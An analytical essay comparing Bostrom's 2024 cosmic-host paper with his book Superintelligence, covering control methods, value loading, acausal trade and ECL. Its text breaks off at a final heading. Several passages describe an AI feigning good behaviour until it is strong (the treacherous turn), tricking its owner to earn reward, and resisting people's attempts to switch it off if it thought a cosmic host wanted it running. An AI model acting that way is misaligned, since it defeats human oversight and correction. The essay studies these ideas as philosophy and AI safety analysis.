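# Nick Bostrom's "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" and its departure from Superintelligence

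## What Superintelligence said about controlling AI and choosing its values

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a draft in outline form, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that far more powerful beings, a "cosmic host", probably exist, and that any superintelligence people build should respect their norms. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The suggestion was surprising from Bostrom, whose best-known book, *Superintelligence*, had asked how people could make such a machine serve human values. *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), a response by a writer who thinks superhuman intelligence already exists, also describes him as a prominent secular thinker.

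That book was *Superintelligence* (2014), which Bostrom wrote as director of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The preface compares humanity's position under a superintelligent machine to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. Humans have the advantage of building the machine. Bostrom thought they could in principle build one that protects human values, and that they had strong reason to. But he thought this looked very difficult and that they would probably get only one attempt.

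### Why a superintelligence would be hard to control

Bostrom's worry rests on two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people mostly want for what it buys. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths. But it implies that a machine could be intelligent enough to run the world and still want only to calculate more digits of pi.

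Philosophers still dispute this. Dung explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent must hold that moral reasoning and knowledge limit which final goals a system can have. Müller and Cannon lean towards this view, and point out that humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and reconsider them. That shows that some minds revise their goals, but it falls well short of showing that every sufficiently intelligent mind would revise them towards morality.

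*Superintelligence* also argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, which is known as the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips will make more of them if it continues to exist, if nobody alters its goal, if it becomes more intelligent, and if it controls more matter and energy. Much the same things would help an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi.

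Together, the theses imply that an AI could be dangerous without malice. An AI with an arbitrary goal would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop people from switching it off. While still weak, it would also have reason to behave well so that its builders don't interfere. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a strong AI drops this pretence.

The control problem is Bostrom's term for ensuring that a superintelligence does not harm its builders' interests. *Superintelligence 13*, a post from Katja Grace's weekly reading group on the forum LessWrong, compares it to the old problem of getting employees to do what their employer wants. A sponsor needs the developers it hires to carry out its wishes. The developers need their AI to do the same, and they can't confirm that it will by watching how it behaves.

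Bostrom divides ways to control AI into two groups. Capability control limits what the AI can do: builders might isolate it, give it incentives, stunt its abilities or set tripwires that shut it down at signs of trouble. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants. The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four types: direct specification (writing down its goals or rules), domesticity (giving it modest ambitions), augmentation (starting with a mind that has decent values and making it more intelligent) and indirect normativity (giving it a procedure for working out what to value, instead of a finished list).

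One of the incentive schemes, which Bostrom called "anthropic capture", already involved unseen powers. An AI that suspects it is living in a computer simulation would behave in ways it expects the simulators to reward.

Bostrom nevertheless regarded capability control as a short-term measure. Restraints have to hold against an AI far better at finding flaws in them than their designers, and a very tightly confined AI does little of the work it was built to do. Unless people intend to keep every superintelligence confined forever, someone has to build one that would do no harm when free.

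### Getting values into a machine

Value loading means getting chosen values into an AI so that it pursues them as its own final goals. Writing the values down directly is difficult because a programmer who tells an AI to promote happiness must define happiness, then define the terms of that definition, and so on until everything rests on operations that a computer can perform. Simple stand-ins for values go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

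Timing is another obstacle. An unintelligent system can't represent an idea like justice, and a superintelligent one that can will already have some goal and reason to defend it. *Superintelligence 20*, the reading group's post on the topic, describes several ways around this. Builders might breed digital agents and keep those with good values, train an AI by reward, or let it acquire values from experience roughly as children do. They might also give it temporary goals and replace these with the intended ones once its concepts were rich enough, which Bostrom calls motivational scaffolding.

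In value learning, the builders supply a description that picks out the right values without listing them, and the AI treats its experience as evidence about what fits the description. *Superintelligence 21* illustrates the difference from reward training with an owner who sometimes remarks that an action was "friendly". An AI trained by reward may want to hear the word and would be willing to trick the owner into repeating it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else it cares about, so tricking the owner would only make the evidence less reliable. One participant in the discussion doubted that the AI could distinguish the word from what it indicates, since both fit the same training data. Another replied that the distinction has to come from the AI's initial assumptions, which the designers would have to get right.

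The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty. Davis argued that an AI able to manipulate people would have to understand their morality, and that its builders could then forbid it to do anything that a chosen set of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. Language models now discuss human morality fluently, so Davis was right that the understanding would come. But he saw no technical difficulty in making an AI that understands morality obey it. The orthogonality thesis calls this into question, because an AI can understand exactly what a moral rule requires without having the goal of following it.

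### Letting the AI work out what to value

Even a perfect method for loading values into an AI would leave open which values to load. People have made grave moral mistakes before and are presumably making some now, and a superintelligence that was given our current values and guarded its goals would make those mistakes permanent. Bostrom's answer starts from a heuristic, described in the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to it whenever feasible. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, don't go that far and want people to heed a superintelligence while exercising their own reason as much as possible.

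Indirect normativity applies deference to the choice of values. Its best-known form is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes this as what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments at its speed, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The AI then acts on those wishes to the extent that most people would want the same things. For example, nearly everyone would presumably still object to being turned into paperclips, so the AI would act on that wish.

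Bostrom saw several attractions in this. It leaves room for moral growth, keeps humanity in charge of its own future, and gives factions less to fight over, because it doesn't build anyone's present creed into the AI. He left open whose wishes to count. He asked about the dead, future people, animals, digital minds and even extraterrestrials, and floated the option of including only the adults alive on Earth when the AI is created. The mathematician Olle Häggström doubted that human wishes would cohere at all. He observed that we want a future with something left to strive for, yet whatever we strive for would make the future better once we had it. Repeating this step may lead to a life of passive bliss, which almost everybody rejects.

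Bostrom paired these technical proposals with a political one, the common good principle: people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. A company could still profit if, for instance, it promised to share with everyone whatever it earned above a trillion dollars a year.

Builders could also tell the AI to do what is morally right, instead of what people want, and leave it to find out what that is. Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, notes that this instruction has content only if moral realism is true, that is, if there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, though the AI could check this and do something else if it is false. Grace also doubts that builders need to commit in advance, since an AI following coherent extrapolated volition would investigate objective morality anyway, to the extent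 that people care about it.

True morality might be terrible for us. Bostrom's example is a form of utilitarianism on which an action is right only if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI acting on it might convert everything within reach into "hedonium", matter organised to generate pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to do that, so we would probably all die.

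A gentler instruction tells the AI to choose, among the morally permissible actions, the one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. This helps if morality permits many actions. But the utilitarian theory in the example permits only the best one, so the result is hedonium again. Davis concluded that nobody should have a superintelligence look for a higher morality, and said he would feel safer with one guided by the morality of 1700 than with one that decided to consider the question for itself.

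Bostrom instead proposed a compromise that depends on the size of what he calls the cosmic endowment, the resources reachable from Earth. He estimated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, and that the endowment could support at least 10⁵⁸ human lives as computer emulations. He assumed that the observable universe contains no other civilisations.

Bostrom suggested on pages 219 and 220 that we could let almost the entire accessible universe become hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would still become hedonium, and humans and other animals would have one galaxy in which to flourish for billions of years. He said he was inclined to prefer this, and that the preference was consistent with placing great weight on morality.

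Häggström, whom Grace quotes at length, thought that reserving the Milky Way for humanity was plainly not a small sacrifice. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant. Within the Milky Way, it might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, a loss that on the utilitarian theory would dwarf every wrong ever committed on Earth. Bostrom measures the sacrifice as a fraction of all the good available, while Häggström measures it in absolute terms. If the utilitarian theory is true, Häggström has the better argument, because the theory judges outcomes by their total good. Still, the compromise shows that in 2014 Bostrom would have kept something back for humanity even if a true morality required giving it up.

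### The Hail Mary

Nobody in 2014 could program an AI to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition. *Superintelligence* therefore sketched a fallback under the heading "Two recent (half-baked) ideas", and Bostrom developed it that December in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*. The name "Hail Mary" comes from the desperate long pass in American football. A comment on the paper's EA Forum page objects that the name is misleading, because the aim was a good chance of a small win.

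The plan is to make the AI want to follow the lead of other superintelligences that might exist elsewhere in the multiverse. In the original version, the AI would copy whatever physical structures it believed they would build. Programmers would therefore have to write code that measures similarity the way people judge it. To us, for example, a large human being resembles a small one more than it resembles a cylinder of its own size and mass.

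A later version replaces the copying with a hypothetical question. Our AI searches its own model of the world for alien superintelligences and predicts how each would respond if a message appeared before it, describing our AI and asking for a program to run. An alien superintelligence might supply a program that implements the extrapolated volition of its creator civilisation, or one that serves only the superintelligence itself.

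Bostrom thought human values would stand a better chance if our AI combined answers from many alien superintelligences and favoured the answers of those likely to be friendly to humans. To combine the answers, he imagined confining the alien programs in separate compartments and letting them negotiate a joint proposal. The ideal filter would select superintelligences with human-friendly values, but it would be very hard to program, so he looked for simpler signs, such as whether a superintelligence began as something like an emulated brain or came out of an artificial evolutionary process. Another filter would admit only superintelligences that arose independently, since an alien AI could otherwise gain votes by copying itself.

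Participants in *Superintelligence 21* raised two objections. The first was that if every civilisation builds an AI that defers to the others, there are no values for any of the AIs to adopt. The second was that predicting alien minds accurately might require simulating them in full, including any suffering they experience.

Value porosity turns the request for guidance into a trade. The builders give their AI a wish that it cannot fulfil alone but that others can fulfil easily, such as that every Hubble volume (a region roughly the size of the observable universe) should contain a "cookie", perhaps a particular one-megabyte file. Aliens who want influence over our AI build the cookie, and our AI gives weight to their wishes in return. The two sides never make contact, and each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. This is called acausal trade. Aliens who wished humanity well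 could use their influence to have our AI help people they know nothing about.

The wish can sit alongside the AI's main goal. If U₁ is the score on that goal and is not negative, Bostrom defines the AI's overall utility as

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂

Here U₂ is the share of independently arising alien AIs that build a cookie, γ sets how much the cookies matter, and ε is a tiny number that makes the cookies count even when U₁ is zero.

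Bostrom gives an example in which value loading fails and the AI wants paperclips. It controls 10¹¹ galaxies, and γ, the weight on U₂, is 0.1. He writes that the AI would trade away 10⁹ galaxies to raise U₂ by one percentage point. This appears to be a slip, since 0.1 × 0.01 × 10¹¹ is 10⁸. He then supposes that the aliens capture only 1% of the gains, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry only 1% of the weight in their decisions. He ends with a thousand galaxies for human benefit, but the formula gives a hundred. Either number would be enough, because many human values are resource-satiable, meaning that a limited share of resources can almost fully meet them. The percentages are only illustrative, and humans would gain nothing this way unless acausal trade works.

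The cookie is also hard to design. It has to be easy for human programmers to specify and for a superintelligence to guess, but hard for another human-level civilisation to think of. Bostrom explains that the human genome would fail, even though it should attract AIs from human-like civilisations. In a sparsely populated universe, probably nobody else shares our DNA. A crowded one would contain AIs seeking almost every possible genome, so an alien AI could build nearly any of them and find an AI that wants it.

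Bostrom presented all this as a second-best option in case nobody could implement coherent extrapolated volition in time. Human benefit was one of his reasons for giving aliens a say, but he wrote that there might also be "some sort of contractarian ground" for it, meaning roughly the kind that a fair agreement among the parties would supply. Sharing influence over our AI might be nice for its own sake, and it might make other civilisations more likely to share influence over theirs. He was not sure that implementing humanity's extrapolated volition would fully satisfy this second reason.

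## The argument that a cosmic host exists and that we should respect its norms

Bostrom (2022) introduced the cosmic host in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, a set of numbered notes. He described human communities as nested inside larger ones, each with its own norms, and asked what might be at the top. He defined the cosmic host as the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence, including any multiverse. Galactic civilisations, the operators of a simulation, superintelligences or a god might qualify.

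The first six sections of the 2024 paper build an argument on this idea. It has four premises:

1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. The host may care about places it does not control, and may influence them indirectly.
3. The host may have norms.
4. We would have prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.

The argument also needs five assumptions that the paper leaves mostly unstated. The members of the host would have to be rational in something like our sense, able to coordinate, and stable in what they want on a cosmic scale. Their wishes would have to give us reasons to act, and somebody would have to be able to discover those wishes. If, for illustration, each assumption had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about one third. Bostrom seems willing to act on low probabilities. He wrote in 2022 that cosmic cooperation is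 worth some investment if it has even a small chance of working.

### Premise 1: A host probably exists

Bostrom thinks a host is likely because one could exist in several ways. For example, we may live in a computer simulation, in which case somebody is running it. His simulation argument is a reason to take this possibility seriously. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of histories like ours, most people with experiences like ours are inside one.

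The universe may also be large enough to contain other advanced civilisations. If it is flat or open in shape, much the same everywhere and topologically simple, then it is infinite and contains infinitely many of them. Measurements show that space is very nearly flat, but they don't settle whether it is infinite. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) cites an analysis that put the probability of exactly flat space at 98.6% or 46.2%, depending on the starting assumptions. Bostrom's argument doesn't require any aliens nearby, and he grants that the observable universe may well contain none.

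Some theories of physics add further universes. Cosmic inflation may produce a vast number of them, and string theory seems to allow for many kinds. Bostrom also lists gods, and superintelligences that humans create in the future.

These routes are only partly independent. A god or a simulator could exist whatever the size of the universe. If we live in a simulation, we may learn little from our telescopes about the world outside it, but then a simulator exists anyway. An infinite universe and an inflationary multiverse are more closely related, because cosmologists who accept eternal inflation generally think our universe is infinite too. The superintelligences we might build don't depend on any of these possibilities, but they would exist only because of us, so they can't be the source of norms that already apply to us.

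Bostrom is more hesitant about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. He imagines a fair quantum coin that determines whether a simulator ever arises. Suppose that on heads one arises and runs 1,000 copies of our history in addition to the original, while on tails there is only the original. If there is just one world, our credence that we live in a simulation should be

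½ × 1000/1001 ≈ 0.4995

If both branches exist, each with a weight of one half, the simulated lives make up this share of the total:

(½ × 1000) / (½ × 1001 + ½ × 1) = 500/501 ≈ 0.998

The first calculation does not use the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Anyone who accepts that assumption assigns heads a probability of 0.998 even with a single world. Other theories of anthropic reasoning, the study of what we can infer from our own existence, reject it.

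Bostrom adds the caveat that the expected number of simulated copies, weighted by branch, is the same with or without many-worlds. A 50% chance of 1,000 copies comes to 500, and so do 1,000 copies in a branch of weight one half. Many-worlds may therefore matter to people who want to know about their own situation, but give no new reason to act to someone who adds up the value of everything impartially.

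All these routes lead to powerful beings, but the definition of a host also requires their preferences to dominate the cosmos. In an infinite universe where nothing travels faster than light, each civilisation controls at most its own neighbourhood. Bostrom can reply that the host may be a set of entities, so all the advanced civilisations count together. That makes the first premise easy to accept, but "the host" then just means everyone powerful, and Bostrom still has to show that they want anything in common.

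### Premise 2: The host may care about places it does not control

Some regions may be out of reach of every member of the host, especially if civilisations are sparse. A member might also choose not to control a region it could control. A simulator may have to avoid interfering for its simulation to be useful, and in some theologies God holds back to leave room for free will. Bostrom compares this to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees it, but they refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy, and they still care what the child chooses.

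The host might care about such places out of benevolence or for strategic reasons. For example, member A may want people on Earth to act in a certain way because it expects member B to predict their actions and respond in a way that matters to A.

The host can indirectly influence people in a region it doesn't control, as in acausal trade, through what they care about elsewhere. If people on Earth want less suffering in a distant galaxy, the civilisation that controls that galaxy could choose to reduce the suffering only if it predicts that they will act as it wishes. Bostrom adds that people may come under the host's control later, for example by meeting aliens, by building a superintelligence that joins the host or, on some religious views, by dying.

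Many advanced civilisations might not want such influence. The novelist Stanisław Lem speculated in 1964 that they merge into their environments after running into limits on growth. Others might hide because they fear attack. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković have proposed that some lie dormant for billions of years, waiting for a colder universe in which computation is more efficient. John Smart suggests in his "transcension hypothesis" that advanced civilisations would consider it wrong to message younger ones, because that would make them all develop alike.

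Armstrong and Sandberg have also given a reason to doubt that everyone stays quiet. Once expansion takes few resources, a breakaway group can expand whatever the majority thinks. In an infinite universe, some civilisations would surely try to influence others. But if they are a small minority of powerful civilisations, it is hard to see why their preferences in particular should bind us morally, though we might still have prudential reasons to pay attention to them.

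### Premise 3: The host may have norms

Cosmic norms are rules or cooperative expectations that may hold among members of the host, much as the Geneva Conventions hold among countries. Bostrom allows that the members might instead ignore one another or be in conflict. He points out that even enemies can favour a common norm, as two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. But wanting an arbitrator doesn't create one, and Bostrom says the norm would need strong enough backing.

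He suggests three ways in which norms could arise. The first is that the host's members develop similar values. Perhaps sufficiently enlightened minds converge, or perhaps societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves drift towards the same values. Even the AIs that civilisations fail to align might nearly all end up misaligned in the same direction. Bostrom doesn't claim that any of these possibilities is likely.

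The orthogonality thesis from *Superintelligence* gives some reason to doubt convergence, since it allows almost any goal to go with high intelligence. Convergence would then have to come from a shared history or shared pressures, and alien histories may be very different from ours. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution does not tend to produce human-like intelligence. Octopuses, for instance, are intelligent and dexterous but have never built a radio telescope. Many animals also do well with simple rules that suit their surroundings and require little of what we would call reasoning. A civilisation that can settle galaxies presumably plans well, so the members of a host may resemble us more than octopuses do, but they could still lack anything like our idea of fairness.

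Norms could also come from contact, as they do among people, but distance makes this harder. Messages between stars take years or millennia, so civilisations would get few chances to build trust, and they could verify each other's promises only near their borders. It might take them fewer resources to influence a distant region than to conquer it, and they might settle on a policy in advance, but this too requires commitments the other side can believe.

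Differences in power are a further problem. A norm holds because several parties expect each other to follow it. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort, it is domination. A simulator's rules for the beings in its simulation could easily be like this. We would be prudent to obey them, but we would need some other reason to think we ought to.

### Cooperation without contact

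The third possibility is that members of the host predict one another's choices and adjust their own accordingly. In 2022 Bostrom mentioned "evidential" coordination as one form this could take. Its best-developed version is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017. In ECL, an agent cooperates with distant agents it cannot affect, because its own choice is evidence that similar agents choose the same way. Unlike acausal trade, which the Hail Mary approach relied on, ECL does not require anyone to work out a deal with a particular partner.

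Chi and Aldred explain the idea with two exact copies of the same person, who can't communicate. Each can press a button that gives them $1 or a button that gives the other copy $2. Under causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best effects. Taking the $1 leaves you a dollar better off whatever your copy does, so you should take it. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act after which you should expect the best outcome. Your copy will do whatever you do, so you should give, because you should expect $2 if you give and $1 if you take.

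The evidential argument weakens as the other person becomes less like you. If they make the same choice as you with probability p, you can expect 2p dollars from giving and 1 + 2(1 − p) from taking. Giving is better only if p is above three quarters.

The philosopher David Lewis thought that evidential decision theory confuses good news with good effects, and wrote in 1981 that it "commends the ostrich as rational". The standard example is a person who enjoys smoking and believes that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that this person should not smoke, just to avoid evidence of having the lesion. Its defenders reply that the person already feels the urge to smoke, so the choice adds no further evidence about the lesion. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) also question Lewis's charge in *Evidential Decision Theory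 and the Ostrich*. They argue that if you want to know how well off you would be after doing something, it is natural to consider only the worlds in which you do it.

ECL applies this reasoning to a universe full of agents who are a little like us. In a toy model, Chi and Aldred imagine a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. Each can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth spread evenly over what everybody values. Your choice raises the probability that other agents choose the same way, by 0.002 for each agent who shares your values and by 0.001 for each of the others. If you produce only what you value, the expected gain for your values is about $21. If you cooperate, it is about $30, nearly all of it from agents whose values differ from yours.

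The result depends on the ratio between the two kinds of influence. On the same figures, if your influence over agents with other values fell from 0.001 to below about 0.0007, roughly a third of your influence over like-minded ones, you would do better not to cooperate. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. DiGiovanni thinks this makes ECL a poor guide for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences. If he is right about superintelligences, that casts doubt on this way of forming cosmic norms, since the host would largely consist of them.

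Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, explains why the correlation may be so fragile. Two agents need compatible decision theories, and they must also have seen compatible evidence and drawn the same conclusions from it. A person's mood, or who happens to tell them about an idea, could break the correlation. Buhler concludes that the agents whose decisions match ours either share our values, which leaves nothing to trade, or have values that we can't predict. He later posted the piece with a warning that it may not reflect his current views. Chi and Aldred are more hopeful. They expect successful agents to reason similarly, and think that very different agents could still face the same abstract choice of whether to cooperate.

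Even where cooperation is possible, there may be little to gain. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers two kinds of agents with different values and equal resources. Let p be the probability that an agent gives to any other agent's being of the other kind, and suppose that benefits grow with the square root of resources. If everyone devotes a share s of their resources to the other kind's values, each agent's expected benefit is proportional to

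(1 − p)√(1 − s) + p√s

When p is one half, the best choice of s makes everyone 41% better off than if nobody cooperated. The improvement falls to 5% when p is a quarter and 0.6% when p is a tenth. Treutlein notes that p can also include doubts about whether the others are similar enough to cooperate, so p could be very low for humans. The gains shrink more slowly as p falls if returns to resources diminish faster, as they do with logarithmic utilities.

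ECL remains a specialised topic. According to its *Overview*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which did some of the research, does not currently count ECL among its priorities. Even if ECL works, its compromise covers agents who reason alike, and they may be only some of the powerful beings in the cosmos.

### Premise 4: We would have reason to respect the norms

We would have a prudential reason, meaning one based on our own interests, to respect cosmic norms if the host cared how we behave and could affect us or things we care about. Bostrom compares our position to that of a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. Even if only the junior manager can affect the worker directly, it helps the worker to know what the senior manager wants. But the worker can find out who the senior manager is, whereas we can't identify the host, and two possible hosts might want opposite things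 from us.

Bostrom also gives three possible grounds for a moral reason. The constitutive ground is that cosmic norms, or some idealised version of them, are part of what morality is. This comes from *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, where he suggests that a society's moral norms are its patterns of praise and blame after slight idealisation. For example, if people condemn an action only because they have a simple fact wrong, the action doesn't violate a real norm. The host would have superintelligence and plenty of time, so it could idealise much further than we can, and may already have done thinking that we can only imagine doing. Its norms would then be a "higher morality" above the local ones.

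Because Bostrom thinks powerful actors have more say in forming norms, his view may seem to let the strong decide what is right. He answers that norms protecting the weak can still arise, and that our word "wrong" may refer to fixed standards. If it does, we could still call a society's behaviour wrong even if its norm was "might makes right", because that society would mean something else by its moral words.

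But the second answer creates a problem for the constitutive ground. If our moral words refer to our own standards, the host's norms may also concern something other than what we call morality. Bostrom says that when two communities are fairly separate, each can treat the other's "ought" as a different concept of little concern to it. We are about as separate from the host as a community could be. He could reply that we are inside the host's community, as a family is inside a country, but a family deals with its country all the time, and it is unclear what would make us members of a community we have never encountered.

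The derivative ground is that ordinary moral reasons for deference or cooperation extend to the host. Bostrom gives three examples. If everyone else in your sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to get your way. A guest may have reason to follow odd house rules. A new immigrant may have reason to obey mildly harmful laws, even when nobody would notice a violation.

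These examples show that we can owe people deference without fearing them. But the passengers have said what they want, the guest has entered someone's home, and the immigrant has joined a country. As far as we know, the cosmic host has asked for nothing, and we are probably not in its home unless we live in a simulation. The train example also works just as well if the other passengers are weak, so it supports considering everyone our actions affect, but not giving special authority to those who dominate the cosmos.

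The epistemic ground applies if there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, would be better at finding them than the average member of the host, which knows more than we do about nearly everything else. This extends the deference that *Superintelligence* recommended towards a superintelligence's beliefs. The epistemic ground is probably the most persuasive of the three, but it supports deferring to the host's opinions about morality, which may differ from its norms, since beings that know what is right might still agree on rules that merely suit them.

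We also have no direct access to the host's opinions. Bostrom suggests imagining how our disputes would look to a neutral observer, or to beings with a different evolutionary origin. In 2022 he had guessed that the norms include not harming things the host probably cares about, promoting cooperation that benefits everyone, contributing to common resources, and being modest. These are sensible, but a considerate person might recommend them without having heard of a cosmic host.

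Another option is to keep resources in reserve until our descendants know more. Bostrom warns that this works only if our descendants would be willing to follow cosmic norms once they knew them. Some prudential reasons for cooperating depend on not knowing one's own position, so a civilisation would lose those reasons if it learned that it had nothing to gain or fear from the host.

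## What the paper asks of AI builders and how far it departs from the book

A superintelligence would probably make many decisions that our descendants would otherwise have made, so its builders may determine whether anyone from Earth ever follows cosmic norms. Bostrom concludes that we have reason to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen". He compares the builders to parents, who have both moral and prudential reasons to raise children who respect the norms of their community.

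### The good cosmic citizen

A good cosmic citizen is a superintelligence or civilisation that respects cosmic norms as its power grows. Bostrom expects it to cooperate widely and contribute to the wider community without over-asserting itself. Its respect for the norms must last as it gains power, because an AI that cooperated only while it was weak would repeat, on a larger scale, the treacherous turn described in *Superintelligence*.

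Cosmic norms may let a civilisation use some of the resources it controls for selfish or idiosyncratic purposes, just as a person can obey the law and still spend most of their salary as they like. The civilisation may also have some say in what the norms should be, but Bostrom thinks the cosmic order, not the civilisation's own moral views, determines how much. Each person, country or civilisation might have one vote. Votes might instead depend on energy or computation, and older or more powerful civilisations might get more of them.

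The choice of scheme could greatly change humanity's share of the votes. Suppose that ten billion humans share the cosmos with one other civilisation, which runs 10²⁰ digital minds. Humanity has half the votes if each civilisation gets one, but only about one ten-billionth if each mind does. We would probably find the first scheme fairer, and the digital minds would probably prefer the second. Bostrom says we shouldn't pick the scheme we like best and insist on it regardless. That seems reasonable, since one side in a dispute doesn't usually get to write the rules for settling it. But one of his schemes gives more votes to the powerful, and he doesn't say whether any scheme would be so unfair that we could reject it.

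If members of the host were in conflict, a good citizen might help end it, as neutral countries sometimes do by offering humanitarian aid or proposing a settlement. Bostrom warns that clumsy meddling can make things worse.

He also thinks the host might judge how we reach our decisions as well as what we decide. He suggests that a "hard maximizing mindset" might itself be wrong and that "game theory may be morally suspect." This is awkward for his own argument, which relies partly on distant agents predicting each other's choices and adjusting to them. Perhaps he means that someone who cooperates only after calculating that they will benefit is a worse citizen than someone who cooperates out of goodwill.

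### Why the host may want superintelligence

The host may have very little influence over our region now. Most people aren't trying to follow cosmic norms and wouldn't know what the norms require, and our technology gives us hardly any power beyond Earth's surface. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better at discovering the norms and understanding the reasons to follow them, and far more able to act on them. If the host cares what happens here, it may therefore want us to build one.

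Whether a cosmic host would welcome a superintelligence built by us depends on what kind we would build. Almost any host would welcome one that shared the host's aims. One with other aims could still be a useful trading partner if it was cooperative, but a quarrelsome one might be worse than none.

Bostrom gives a limiting case to show why a host-aligned AI would be so widely welcome: it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. Suppose, for illustration, that a new superintelligence is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the host. If it keeps running regardless, its average value is −5, and the host would rather we built nothing. If it shuts down whenever it is unwelcome, its average value is +5. The AI doesn't have to be infallible either. If it misjudges the host's wishes with probability e, its average value is

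½ × 10(1 − e) − ½ × 20e = 5 − 15e

This is positive as long as the AI is right more than two thirds of the time.

Bostrom notes that creating an AI that later stops may not be equivalent to never creating it, since it could, for example, do harm before it stopped. A larger problem is that the builders would have to load the aim of serving the host into the AI, and even familiar human values are difficult to load. The AI's willingness to shut down also might not help people. If they wanted to switch it off but it thought the host wanted it to continue, it would have reason to resist them.

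### Which delays would matter

A host that wants superintelligence might also care when it arrives. Bostrom tentatively thinks the passage of time matters little in itself, because a century is negligible on an astronomical timescale. Timing would matter more if the host cared about beings alive now. He estimates that about 5% of all humans who have ever lived are alive today, and that around 60 million die each year. That is about 0.7% of the living, though he gives it as 1.4%. He also guesses that the number and sophistication of digital minds may double roughly every year. If so, a one-year pause in AI capabilities just before superintelligence could more than double the amount of digital life that exists before superintelligence arrives.

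If we live in a simulation, delaying superintelligence might also change how much computation the simulation needs. It might need less if the simulators plan to stop it in a fixed year, but it would need more if they plan to stop it when superintelligence arrives, because they would have to simulate the extra years.

Bostrom thinks the host would be more concerned about delays that might prevent superintelligence altogether than about delays that only postpone it. If the host would benefit from our superintelligence for a billion years, a century's delay would reduce that benefit by one ten-millionth. A delay that added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of our never building superintelligence would reduce the expected benefit by one thousandth, which is 10,000 times as much.

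Bostrom thinks it plausible that most delays would add to this chance. He allows for exceptions, such as a race to superintelligence that ends in a ruinous war. But he expects the risk of extinction to rise as weapons and biotechnology advance, and he worries that civilisation could stagnate permanently. Automated censorship and lie detectors, for example, might let a regime enforce one outlook forever. We might not notice when such stagnation became inevitable, just as a supertanker keeps moving for a while after its engine is destroyed.

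Bostrom contrasts two six-month pauses. In the first, a developer about a year ahead of its closest competitor works out how to build superintelligence, then voluntarily waits while it double-checks its safety mechanisms. In the second, opponents of AI persuade world leaders to stop everyone from running advanced AI models shortly before superintelligence becomes possible. He thinks the global moratorium would do more to increase the chance that superintelligence never arrives. The developer's pause is limited because competitors will eventually catch up. During a moratorium, public opinion might harden and the agencies enforcing it might become more powerful, so six months could turn into much longer.

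Besides differing in who decides to pause, the two cases differ in that the developer has a definite use for its six months, while Bostrom doesn't say what researchers would do during the moratorium. Governments could make a moratorium less likely to become permanent by having it expire unless they renewed it. Competition limits the developer's pause, so if its safety checks find a problem that takes two years to solve, a competitor may build superintelligence first. That might suit a host that mainly fears we will never build superintelligence, but it should worry people who fear a misaligned one.

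Bostrom is much less sure how timing would affect the AI's character. More time might let researchers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue its intended goals or values, though the host might not want us to solve it. Unused computing power might also accumulate in that time, making AI improve more explosively once the breakthrough came.

### When the host would want alignment

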